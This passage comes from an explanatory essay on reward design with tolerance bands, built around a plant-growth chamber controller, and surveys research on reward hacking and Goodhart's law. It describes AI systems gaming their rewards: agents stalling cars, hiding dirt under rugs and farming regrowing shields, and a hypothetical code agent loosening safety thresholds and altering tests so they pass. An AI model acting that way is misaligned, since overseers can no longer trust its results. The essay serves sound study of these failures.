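Some tolerances do mark genuine indifference. *ColorVideoVDP* (2024) presents software that predicts how visible the difference between two images is, and suggests using it to set tolerances for the red, green and blue light of a display. A manufacturer would simulate small shifts in each colour, predict how noticeable they are in sample images, and use a study with viewers to decide how much is acceptable. If nobody can see a shift at the limit, a display at the edge of the band is as good as one on target. Trials showing that seedlings grow equally well at 0 and 0.5 °C of error would also justify the flat stretch in the chamber's reward.

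Often, though, a band reflects what the equipment could do. Trip, who worked at Philips, calls specifications "in general rather random limits", which exist because variation keeps the target out of reach. The grower may have said 0.5 °C because the old heater couldn't do better, or because a smaller error wasn't worth the electricity. In the second case, the reward counts the cost of electricity twice, in the energy penalty and in the flat stretch. With a more efficient heater, the grower would want a narrower band, but the formula would keep the old one.

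A band can also depend on errors cancelling out. For example, each part in a stack of nine might be allowed to be up to 0.1 millimetres too thick or too thin. If every part is off by the full 0.1 millimetres but in a random direction, the stack is typically off by about 0.3 millimetres. If an optimiser makes every part 0.1 millimetres too thin to save material, the stack is off by 0.9 millimetres. *Inertial tolerancing and capability indices in an assembly production* (2010) avoids this by limiting a batch's typical distance from the target instead of the share of parts outside the limits. It calculates that distance from the same sum of variance and squared offset as Taguchi's average loss.

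For the chamber, the simplest fix is to add a small slope to the reward inside the band. If each degree of error between 0 and 0.5 °C subtracts 0.6 points, a controller that holds a steady temperature will move to the target whenever keeping the chamber one degree warmer takes less than 2 kWh a day. If it takes more, the controller will stay at the edge of the band, so the designer needs to know roughly how much energy the extra warmth takes before choosing the slope.

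If the grower really was indifferent to temperatures within the band, the repair wastes energy, because the controller may use up to 1 kWh a day to remove a harmless error. The controller may also break one of the grower's other limits to perfect a temperature that was already acceptable. Moving the temperature from the edge of its band to the target now gains 0.3 points, as much as the penalty for letting humidity drift 1.5 percentage points outside its band.

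Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DrawScore*, use a curve that slopes everywhere inside the tolerance. They score computer-generated designs of mechanical parts by comparing their engineering drawings with those of the correct part. For a point that lies a distance *d* from the nearest matching line, with a tolerance σ, the penalty is

1 − exp(−*d*² / 2σ²)

This is an upside-down bell curve. Near zero it is almost exactly Taguchi's parabola, and far from zero it levels off at 1. At the tolerance, the penalty is already 0.39. When Chen and colleagues moved a part's bolt holes by 0.9 millimetres, still within the tolerance, their score fell to 95.94 per cent, while a standard score with a sharp threshold stayed at 100 per cent. Quality engineers had already proposed curves of this family. According to *The establishment and application of quality gain-loss function*, the purpose was to put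 an upper bound on Taguchi's loss.

### Giving up on a specification

The chamber's penalties are also capped, and a controller can exploit this. On a dry winter day, keeping humidity inside its band might bring consumption to 17 kWh, for an energy penalty of 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 points. With the humidifier off, consumption drops to 10 kWh and humidity ends up 40 percentage points from its target. The humidity penalty stops growing at 15 percentage points of error, so this loses only 2.0 points, and the controller leaves the humidifier off.

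This differs from the ordinary trade-off, where both specifications are inside their sloping ranges and each percentage point of humidity is worth 0.67 kWh. At that rate, removing a 40-point error would justify using about 23 kWh, but the flat tail reduces this to 6.7 kWh. In general, a specification can subtract at most its weight, so the controller leaves it unmet whenever meeting it would lose more than that on the others.

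Temperature has a weight of 5, and energy can subtract at most 3 points, so a controller that can bring the temperature fully into its band will never give that up to save electricity. It may stop heating, though, if it can only bring the temperature closer to the band. During a cold snap, the heater might run at full power, use 20 kWh and still leave the chamber 1.4 °C too cold. The penalty would be 6, with 3 for temperature and 3 for energy. Switching the heater off might leave the chamber 8 °C too cold but bring consumption below 10 kWh, for a penalty of 5. The controller would therefore get a higher reward for switching the heater off, even though the seedlings need it most on such days.

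Letting the penalties keep growing beyond the outer breakpoint removes both incentives. If the straight lines continue, a humidity error of 40 points subtracts 7 from the reward instead of 2, and a temperature error of 8 °C subtracts 25 instead of 5. The designer has to change the energy curve as well. Otherwise, electricity use beyond 20 kWh adds no further penalty, and the controller can use any amount to reduce the other errors slightly.

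Without an upper bound on the penalty, however, a single extreme value can dominate the reward. If a faulty sensor reports an error of 200 °C, the straight line subtracts 665 points and a squared curve subtracts more than 88,000, whereas the original formula never subtracts more than 10 for a day. Training that compares attempts with one another, as in circuit sizing, would then mostly separate them by whether they had the faulty sensor.

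A compromise is to let the penalty keep rising beyond the outer breakpoint at a tenth of its former rate. Leaving the humidifier off on the dry day then loses 2.5 points, compared with 2.1 for running it, and leaving the heater off on the cold day loses 7, compared with 6 for running it. The faulty sensor subtracts 71 points. But the controller will still stop controlling humidity if keeping it in the band takes more than 18.3 kWh.

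### Which errors a growing penalty hides

For machine parts, Chen and colleagues argue for saturation. The common scores for a generated part measure the distance from each point on one model to the other model, turn that distance into a penalty and average the penalties. An error's influence on the score is then the share of points it affects multiplied by their average penalty.

Suppose the error is a missing hole. If the hole were half as wide and half as deep, the error would affect a quarter as many points on the part's surface. If the penalty grows with distance, the average penalty also halves, because the affected points lie closer to the other surface, and the error's influence falls to an eighth. If the penalty is already saturated, the influence falls only to a quarter. Chen and colleagues compare lines in a drawing instead of surfaces. Halving the hole's dimensions then halves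 the length of line affected, so with a saturated penalty the influence falls only to a half.

In general, shrinking an error by a factor *t* multiplies its influence by *t*ᵏ⁺ᵠ. Here *k* is 3 for volumes, 2 for surfaces and 1 for lines, and *q* is 0 for a saturating penalty and 1 for one that grows in proportion to distance. (On lines, *q* can also be 0 for a growing penalty, if the other drawing has no corresponding line nearby.)

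Chen and colleagues tested this by removing holes with radii from 16 millimetres down to 1. For all five scores they compared, the measured exponent was within 0.2 of the predicted one. The formula predicts that the error's influence falls from the largest hole to the smallest by a factor of 4,096 for the growing penalty on surfaces, 256 for the saturating penalty on surfaces and 16 for the saturating penalty on lines. A small hole in the wrong place can make a part useless, so a score that barely changes when a small hole is misplaced is a poor guide to whether the part will work.

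Saturation alone doesn't prevent this. The usual measure of how much two volumes overlap also has a saturating penalty, but small features still have little effect on the score because they take up so little volume. Of 1,007 designs by AI systems that scored at least 95 per cent on overlap, 190 scored below 95 on DrawScore.

Saturation makes sense for a misplaced hole, because the part is usually scrap whether the hole is 5 or 20 millimetres out. This reasoning doesn't apply to the chamber, because seedlings are likely to suffer more the drier the air gets.

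A flat tail also makes learning harder. When Chen and colleagues used DrawScore as a reward to train a 4-billion-parameter language model, they first had to rescale the model's designs to the correct size, because the model often got the size wrong and every design in a group would otherwise have scored zero.

The training results favour DrawScore only slightly. On 153 parts the model hadn't seen, training with DrawScore raised the average DrawScore from 0.242 to 0.272, but training with volume overlap raised it to 0.263 and gave better overlap, at 0.484 compared with 0.445. Training with a sharp distance threshold scored 0.362 even on that reward's own measure, while training with volume overlap scored 0.407. The only reward with a growing penalty, based on the distance between sharp edges, lowered DrawScore to 0.220. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward leaving out curved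 outlines. None of the training runs changed only the shape of the penalty, so they don't show how much that shape matters for learning.

### Short disasters

Because the chamber's reward uses the day's average temperature error, it can miss a brief extreme. The designer might try to fix this by applying the same curve to each hour and adding up the results. An hour spent 10 °C off would subtract 5 points, the most that any hour can. But a day spent 1 °C off would subtract 1.67 points an hour, or 40 points in total. The controller would therefore accept seven hours at 10 °C off to avoid one slightly cold day, although any one of those hours might kill the seedlings.

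A sum also doesn't depend on the order of events. Twenty-four bad hours in a row subtract the same amount as twenty-four scattered over the 20 days with time to recover in between, but plants may respond very differently to the two.

Removing the upper bound helps only if the curve also gets steeper. If the straight line continues, the bad hour subtracts 32 points, still less than the 40 for the mild day. With a squared curve, the bad hour subtracts 201 points and the mild day 13, so the bad hour counts as worse, as the grower would want. But the squared curve also makes the controller more tolerant of small errors and brings back the problem of the faulty sensor.

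The designer can instead leave the curve unchanged and add a term for the worst moment. Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to viewpoints, drawing each part from three sides and keeping only the lowest of the three scores. If a part has a square hole instead of a round one of the same width, two of the drawings look correct, and averaging the scores would reduce the error to a third.

In the chamber, the extra term could subtract 10 points for every degree beyond 2 °C that the worst hour of the run is from the target. An hour 10 °C off would then subtract 85 points in total, compared with 40 for the mild day. The term shouldn't start at the inner breakpoint of 0.5 °C, because it would then penalise random variation. If hourly temperatures vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, even a controller that aims exactly for the target will have a worst hour about 0.65 °C off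 in a 480-hour run.

A worst-moment term gives a controller that has had one accident little reason to prevent another that is no worse than the first. After one hour at 10 °C off, a second hour at 9 °C off adds nothing to the term and loses only the usual 5 points. Using the worst hour of each day instead of the whole run limits this problem to the rest of the day. The controller also needs to know how bad the worst hour has been so far, because the best action depends on it. The grower still has to set the penalty of 10 points per degree, for instance by saying how many mildly cold days they would accept to avoid one dangerous hour.

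## What does theory say about optimising an imperfect reward?

The faults described so far come from particular curves, weights and breakpoints, so a designer might try to fix them one at a time. Theorists study what can go wrong when a system optimises any reward that differs from the intended objective. Their results depend on assumptions, only some of which hold for banded rewards.

### Values that the reward leaves out

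In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward includes only some of them. More of each attribute is always better, but they all draw on the same limited resources. The reward rises whenever an attribute it includes rises.

If the robot reaches a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that is in the reward, and score higher.

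This isn't necessarily bad, because the gains may outweigh the losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the person is sure to lose. Loosely, the condition is that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for this to hold. If the condition holds and an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, optimisation eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level.

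Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The reward mentions only revenue and engagement. Suppose these start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Reward | Total value |
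|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, revenue and engagement are scarce, so the designers have listed exactly what needs improving. By the midpoint the list is out of date, and further optimisation does more harm than good. The grower's list omits light, and it can go out of date in the same way if it includes only what the old thermostat controlled badly.

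A banded reward breaks one of the assumptions, because it stops rising once a specification is inside its band. Suppose that full light takes 6 kWh a day, heating and humidifying together take another 6, and the warmth from the lamps is negligible. The total of 12 kWh loses 0.6 points. The controller can avoid this loss by dimming the lamps to 4 kWh, which brings the total down to 10 kWh and inside its band. Dimming them further adds no points, so the seedlings keep two thirds of their light. On a cold day, when heating and humidifying take between 10 and 20 kWh, every kWh saved on light adds 0.3 points, and the highest-scoring policy switches the lamps off.

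### Is a tolerance band a harmless simplification?

A tolerance band ignores some differences in error size rather than leaving out whole attributes. It treats errors of 0.1 and 0.5 °C as equal, and errors of 2 and 8 °C as equal, but it never ranks a larger error above a smaller one.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define two relations between rewards in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. One reward is a simplification of another if it gives equal rank to some policies that the other ranks differently, keeps all the other's ties and never reverses its order.

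Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable. A reward that gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the others is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A reward that ignores differences in the rooms' values can also be hackable or unhackable, depending on those values. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the last room is worth 3 instead, the same reward is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the first two rooms (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning the last one alone.

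The robot has only eight policies, but a trained controller usually has infinitely many, because it can choose each action with any probability. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for such sets of policies, two rewards can avoid all conflict only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The result still holds when we consider only policies that score nearly the maximum, or only policies that hardly ever act at random.

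This happens because the reward ranks policies by their average penalty. In the chamber, a policy that leaves the temperature 1.1 °C off every day has an average penalty of 0.4 before weighting, and so does one that is exactly on target on 60 per cent of days and 2 °C off on the rest. Suppose the grower would accept such a mixture over the steady policy only if at least 80 per cent of its days were on target. A mixture with 70 per cent has a penalty of 0.3, so it outranks the steady policy, although the grower would choose the steady one. Whenever the grower's threshold differs from the percentage at which the two penalties are equal, some mixture between those percentages will be ranked contrary to the grower's preference.

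The flat stretch inside the band can also cause a reversal. Suppose one 20-day run is 0.5 °C off every day, and another is on target for 19 days and 0.6 °C off on the last. The first loses nothing and the second loses a third of a point. But if harm to the seedlings grows with the square of the error, the first run does about fourteen times as much harm. The band treats some unequal days as equal but never ranks a worse day above a better one, so the reversal comes from adding up the days. Skalse and colleagues use a similar example, in which the true reward is a bell curve and the stated one is a step. Moving at random to one of two places can then score higher than staying put on the true reward but lower on the stated one.

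If the grower really is indifferent between values in the flat part of the band, the band avoids the problem in the second example. Its slope and tail must still match how the grower weighs risks.

The results are more favourable when there are only finitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if at least two of these policies behave differently, every true reward has a non-trivial unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently. If no two policies tie on the true reward, a non-trivial simplification also exists. A grower choosing among ten preset programmes can test a banded reward by checking all 45 pairs. The same reward may be harmless for that choice but hackable once a controller can adjust everything continuously.

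The theorem covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and it assumes that the intended objective is itself a sum of rewards. It also counts any reversal, however tiny or unlikely. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. They suggest counting only reversals that lose more than some minimum amount of true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead proves a result about just two policies, the best one under a repaired reward and a reference policy. For the grower, the corresponding question would be whether the trained controller is worse than the old thermostat, which matters more than whether the reward misranks two policies nobody will use.

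### Four forms of Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart stated a version in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse when authorities use them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind the law, each of which can affect a banded reward.

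The regressional form comes from noise. Suppose the grower tries a hundred settings for a day each and keeps the one with the best reading. That setting is probably good, but probably also lucky. If luck and true quality vary equally and both follow bell curves, then on average half of the setting's apparent advantage over the average setting will disappear when the grower repeats the test. A band weakens this effect because a reading far inside it earns no more than one just inside, but a setting whose true value is just outside the band can still pass on a lucky day. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat, because ordinary statistics can correct for it.

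In the extremal form, optimisation moves the system into conditions where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. A breakpoint that the grower learned from an ordinary thermostat can fail in the same way, and so can the flat tail beyond the outer breakpoint.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between goal and measure is very large, and that long-tailed gaps make harm more likely. Capping a penalty lets this gap grow, because the harm from a larger error can keep increasing after the penalty has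 stopped increasing.

The causal form arises when an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. A controller that can steer a fan might blow warm air over the temperature sensor while the seedlings stay cold. Even if the breakpoints were perfect, the reward would still be wrong, because they apply to the sensor reading rather than to the seedlings' temperature.

The adversarial form requires someone else with their own goals. For example, if the grower pays a contractor for each day the sensor readings stay inside the bands, the contractor has a reason to mount the sensor in the most stable corner of the chamber.

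### Why performance can rise before it falls

In the recommendation example, total value rose from 16 to 20 before it fell. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this pattern with geometry. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later steps for less. These frequencies make each policy a point in a shape with flat sides. Any reward works like a constant slope across the shape. Training moves roughly in the steepest direction until it hits a side, and then has to follow that side.

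Optimising an imperfect reward can raise the true reward at first and then lower it. Suppose a triangular field has corners at the starting point, 3 metres east of it and 3 metres north of it. The true reward is the number of metres east, while the stated reward gives 1 point per metre east and 2 per metre north. The path that raises the stated reward fastest reaches the fence at 1 metre east and 2 metres north, where the stated reward is 5 and the true reward is 1. Following the fence from there to the northern corner raises the stated reward to 6 but lowers the true reward to 0.

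If the points are swapped, so that a metre east earns 2 and a metre north earns 1, the path meets the fence at 2 metres east and 1 metre north. It then follows the fence to the eastern corner, where the true reward reaches its maximum of 3. The stated reward is still wrong, but its direction differs from the true one by 27 degrees instead of 63, and turning at the fence doesn't lower the true reward.

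Something similar can happen in the chamber. An untrained controller wastes electricity and gets the temperature wrong, so early training improves both the reward and the seedlings. After that, further gains in reward may come from dimming the lamps.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the true return peaks and then falls in small artificial environments, including grids, branching trees and random worlds. They drew pairs of rewards at random and blended them to get stated rewards at various distances from the true one. The true return fell after a peak in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Because the rewards were random, this figure is not the failure rate of rewards that engineers design, but it does show that the drop is not a fluke, even though it doesn't always happen.

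They also derive a rule for when to stop. The designer sets an upper limit on the angle between the stated and true rewards, and training stops when the gain in stated reward per unit of change in the policy falls below the sine of that angle times the steepest possible gain. At the fence in the field, the gain drops to 32 per cent of its earlier rate, so training stops there if the designer's limit is above about 18 degrees. In the first version, this preserves a true reward of 1 that would otherwise fall to 0. In the second version, it gives up a third of the attainable true reward without any benefit.

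In the experiments, too, the rule prevented every drop but lost reward, between 10 and 44 per cent on average, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a sound limit on the angle, which a list of breakpoints doesn't provide.

### Does the pressure stop when every penalty is zero?

Bands seem to offer protection that other rewards lack. Once every deviation is below its inner breakpoint, the reward is at its maximum, and the controller cannot increase it by reducing the deviations further. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, who studied how people make decisions, called accepting a good enough option instead of searching for the best one "satisficing". A grower who says that half a degree is fine is satisficing, and the band builds this attitude into the reward.

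The protection worked on the mild day, when the lamps dimmed by a third and then stopped dimming. A reward that kept rising with every kWh saved would have pushed the light to zero.

But a maximum score doesn't determine which of the top-scoring policies the controller will adopt. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that reducing a complex aim to a simple score gives very different behaviours the same score, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one. In the chamber, lamps at 4 kWh and lamps switched off both score 0 on a mild day. The controller learns one or the other depending on where training started and what it happened to try. A controller that starts from the grower's usual settings will probably keep some light, but the reward doesn't require it.

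The expected penalty may also never be exactly zero. If the controller aims exactly for the target temperature and the daily offset has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, the error will occasionally exceed 0.5 °C, and the expected penalty will be about 0.003 points a day. If switching off the lamps reduces the standard deviation to 0.15 °C, the expected penalty drops to about 0.0001. A perfect optimiser would leave the seedlings in the dark to gain about 0.003 points a day. In practice, such a small difference might have no effect on training, so a weak optimiser is safer here than a strong one.

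The protection disappears altogether when the controller can't meet all the bands at once. The controller is then on a sloped part of the reward, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument applies again, as it did on the cold day when the lamps went off. Some designers create this situation on purpose, as with the radiotherapy scorecards whose full score is out of reach. Optimisers trained on such rewards will hardly ever reach a flat part.

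Jessica Taylor's quantilizers deal with the arbitrary choice by adding information about what people normally do. MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, describes the method in its announcement *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks a collection of ordinary actions by the reward and picks one at random from the top share *q*, such as the top tenth. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the collection, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of ordinary behaviour.

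For the chamber, the collection could be a thousand settings that experienced growers have used. If one of them has the lamps off, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks it at most once in a hundred times, however well it scores. Bands work well with this method. If 300 of the settings have no penalty, the quantilizer can draw from all 300 without giving up any reward, which lowers the maximum chance of picking the one with the lamps off to one in 300. Drawing from only the top 100 would mean breaking ties among the 300, and the formal definition in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) allows ties to be broken in any order.

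The guarantee weakens when the choice is repeated. If the growers' settings are independent from day to day, the chance of two dark days in a row is one in a million. A quantilizer that picks a new setting each day from the top tenth can raise this to one in ten thousand, a hundredfold increase instead of a tenfold one. Choosing a policy for the whole run avoids the problem, but the grower then needs a collection of whole runs.

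Carey adds that the guarantee also requires a limit on how far the stated reward can understate the true value of an action. Without that limit, only plain imitation of the demonstrations keeps a guarantee. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, such as rewarding a hopping robot for leaning forward when the real aim was to stay up and move ahead. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited flaws in the reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better on the true aim. However, a quantilizer was clearly better than imitation only for the hopping robot, and only when it copied the top 1 per cent of demonstrations. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

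### How far the losses can go

A controller that falls short of the best policy may still be a great improvement, so distance from the best policy is a poor measure of danger. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two other reference points. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the system. The orthogonal value is what they would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences, and it is typically far worse. A result is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value.

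Suppose 90 of 100 seedlings survive under the old thermostat, and none would survive in conditions set without regard to what plants need. A trained controller that keeps 81 alive loses a tenth of the old thermostat's benefit, while one that leaves the chamber dark and kills every seedling loses all of it.

In an earlier paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer must tell a perfectly capable optimiser to keep it above a safety threshold. They consider rewards that judge only outcomes, and they measure the information about the designer's preferences in bits. Under their assumptions,

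bits needed ≥ *D* / *p*

Here *p* is the chance of achieving the single most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments the system might face. *D* is the gap between the safety threshold and the result of optimising a reward unrelated to human preferences, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If true value is 0.5 at the threshold and about 0.01 after optimising an unrelated reward, *D* is 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the designer then has to supply at least 2.3 million bits. The nine numbers in the grower's table take up 288 bits, at the usual 32 bits each.

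The theorem gives the grower little reason to worry, however, because it assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, whereas a tolerance band gives information about a whole range of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and *p* becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable group. A competent chamber controller can nearly always reach the group "everything inside its band". If the grower's groups were uniform in value, *p* would be close to 1 and the requirement would fall to a few bits. They aren't uniform, because the table leaves out light, but the grower can fix that by adding a fourth line.

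Marklund and colleagues are more worried about systems that act in complicated surroundings. They imagine a software agent that maintains the code for a power grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who thinks of either trick can forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. They argue that grouping similar outcomes hardly helps in such a case, because outcomes similar to a hard-to-reach one tend to be equally hard to reach.

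In their proofs, the danger comes from competence. A random policy on the grid would be unlikely to get a code change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. They also prove that limited optimisation can help. However little information the designer provides, optimising some reward to some moderate degree beats the best policy chosen without any information, provided that such uninformed policies sometimes differ in value. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, guarantees that a right amount of optimisation exists for a suitable reward, but it doesn't specify that amount for a particular reward.

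## What has happened when systems were trained on such rewards?

In theory, optimising an imperfect reward can help at first and do harm later. Researchers can test this in simulations, where they can measure the intended objective separately from the stated reward. Most of the rewards in these experiments were weighted sums, simple counts or lists of yes-or-no criteria, without tolerance bands. The results therefore apply to banded rewards mainly where both kinds of reward can have the same fault, such as a missing specification or a badly chosen weight.

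### Nine flawed rewards

In an early systematic study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on each reward, and scored them on the reward intended for that task. The tasks were driving some of the cars on a busy highway, setting social-distancing rules for a city modelled on Austin, Texas, dosing insulin for a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The traffic and pandemic rewards were weighted sums without tolerance bands.

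The flaws are of three types. A misweighted reward includes the right quantities but gets their relative importance wrong, as if the chamber's designer had given energy a weight of 6 instead of 3. An ontological error replaces one quantity with another meant to capture the same idea, such as using the air temperature at the sensor instead of the temperature of the leaves. A reward with the wrong scope measures the right quantity in too few places or at too few times, such as the chamber's temperature only during the day.

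| Type of error | Rewards tested | Intended reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong quantity | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wrong weights did the least harm, but four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and the outcome depends on how far the researchers moved the weights. The categories of error also overlap. One pandemic reward leaves out political cost. Pan and colleagues class this as an ontological error, but it is equivalent to giving political cost a weight of 0.

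The drops appeared as the agents became more capable. Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. In one traffic task, cars have to merge onto a highway from a ramp. The intended reward favored short commutes and gentle acceleration, but the stated reward replaced commute time with average speed. Small networks learned to merge, slowing the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size instead stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

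Keeping one car waiting on the ramp can raise the reward because it raises the average speed. Suppose merging slows all twenty cars to 28 metres per second. If one car stays stopped on the ramp and the other nineteen drive at 30, the average is 28.5, so the reward is higher even though one driver never finishes the trip. A designer who had tested only small networks would not have seen this problem.

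The pandemic case is more debatable because a public health official might call the learned policy a success. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counted as a failure under the intended reward because restrictions without visible illness are politically unpopular.

Some flawed rewards did no harm. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and then measured the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points at checkpoints, so the score rose along with the reward. Some agents, though, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without playing. Another Riverraid reward gave too little weight to smooth movement. With that reward, the intended reward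 did not drop as networks grew, but it rose and then fell with longer training.

Checking that the stated and intended rewards rise and fall together can miss such faults. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs per agent and found it positive in most cases, including some where training on the stated reward lowered the intended one. It was negative only in the merging task with average speed. A correlation across one agent's runs doesn't show what a different agent will do.

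### A clinical risk score without a price for insulin

The diabetes task has the reward that comes closest to an expert's tolerance band. Every five minutes, the agent sees the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and decides how much insulin to give. Its reward is based on a risk measure that medical researchers developed to reflect how likely the patient is to have an acute episode of low blood sugar. The measure is a single clinical score, without weighted terms or a list of bands.

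Larger networks further reduced the risk, which the reward penalized, but they also gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues judge the treatment from the position of a patient who struggles to afford it and wants the lowest expected cost of insulin and hospital visits combined. They put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger network's treatment cost more overall, so it used more than 4,200 extra units for each visit it prevented.

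The risk measure was sound as a measure of risk, but it had no term for insulin, so the agent had no reason to use less. The intended reward can also be criticised, because it counts only the price of the hospital visit as the benefit of avoiding a dangerous episode. A patient with good insurance might prefer the larger network's treatment, and most patients would presumably want some balance of risk and cost. An expert can supply a sound curve for one specification without considering what the patient would give up for it.

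### A gap that can be counted exactly

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, deliberately built a fault into a reward, in a world small enough to account for every point. A robot has 40 steps to clean four dirty cells on a 25-cell grid. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to a bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The stated reward counts the cells that a cheap sensor reads as clean, including those under a rug. The intended reward counts units delivered to the bin. Neither reward uses tolerance bands or weights.

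Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One always covered the dirt, and it reached the maximum reading of 24 every time but delivered nothing. The other always carried dirt to the bin, and it averaged a reading of 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units. The stated reward is nearly the same for both, but covering takes a single action and delivery takes a long sequence, so a learner is much more likely to discover covering first. A network trained for 500 runs on one fixed layout ended with a reading of 23, two covered cells and no deliveries.

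Every dirty cell that stops registering must have been covered, delivered to the bin, or emptied by a robot that is still carrying the dirt when time runs out. If the cost is 1 for each covered unit and 1 for a unit still on board at the end, then

gain in stated reward = units delivered + cost

The remedy subtracts twice the cost during training. Osei also filled half of each training batch with recorded runs of the honest policy. After 800 runs, the trained policy covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. The sensor reading was still 23.

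The penalty helps because the stated gain minus twice the cost equals the units delivered minus the cost. The penalty therefore restores the intended reward and adds a fine, although the agent never receives the intended reward directly. This works only because the designer already knew both tricks and could detect them.

The penalty alone was not enough. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the recorded runs in the program's memory, and deliveries fell back towards the untreated level. Osei didn't test the recorded runs without the penalty, so their separate effect is unknown.

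The reported figures also contain two small errors. The treated robot has a cost of 1 and no covered cells, so it must have ended the run still carrying dirt, although Osei describes its policy as free of abandonment. The untreated robot started with 20 clean cells and ended with 23, a gain of 3, not the reported 2.

Osei also derives a guarantee that if training caps the cost at some number *K*, the units delivered in every run are at least the stated gain minus *K*. But a robot that stands still also satisfies this, because it delivers nothing and its stated gain is zero. The cap therefore limits deception but doesn't ensure that any cleaning gets done. Osei has not yet tested the cap.

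### Three cases from practice

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers. Because the cases were chosen for being surprising, the collection can't show how often rewards fail, but some of the accounts trace a failure to a particular term in a score.

In 2019, researchers trained teams of agents to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. To help the agents learn, the reward added points for damage to an enemy's health and points for damage to its shield, with no tolerance band on either term. Some enemies' shields grow back, and the agents learned to wait for that and attack again instead of killing the enemy. Killing an enemy with 50 points of health and 50 of shield earns 100 points once, but each time the shield regrows, the agents can earn up to 50 more.

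In experiments without the helper terms, the agents ran out of the area where the researchers' software controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over and fought rather well, so the reward went up even though the agents had learned nothing about fighting.

An older case shows the danger of partial credit. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used simulated evolution to configure a real circuit as an oscillator, which should produce a steady wave at 25,000 cycles per second. Their score rewarded circuits for producing any signal, matching the target frequency and keeping it steady. The reward for any signal was meant to give early circuits something to build on, as a wide outer breakpoint does. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio, amplifying waves it picked up from nearby computers. The score was based on only 2 milliseconds of output, or 50 cycles of the target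 wave, and the signal was steady enough over that time, although an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly.

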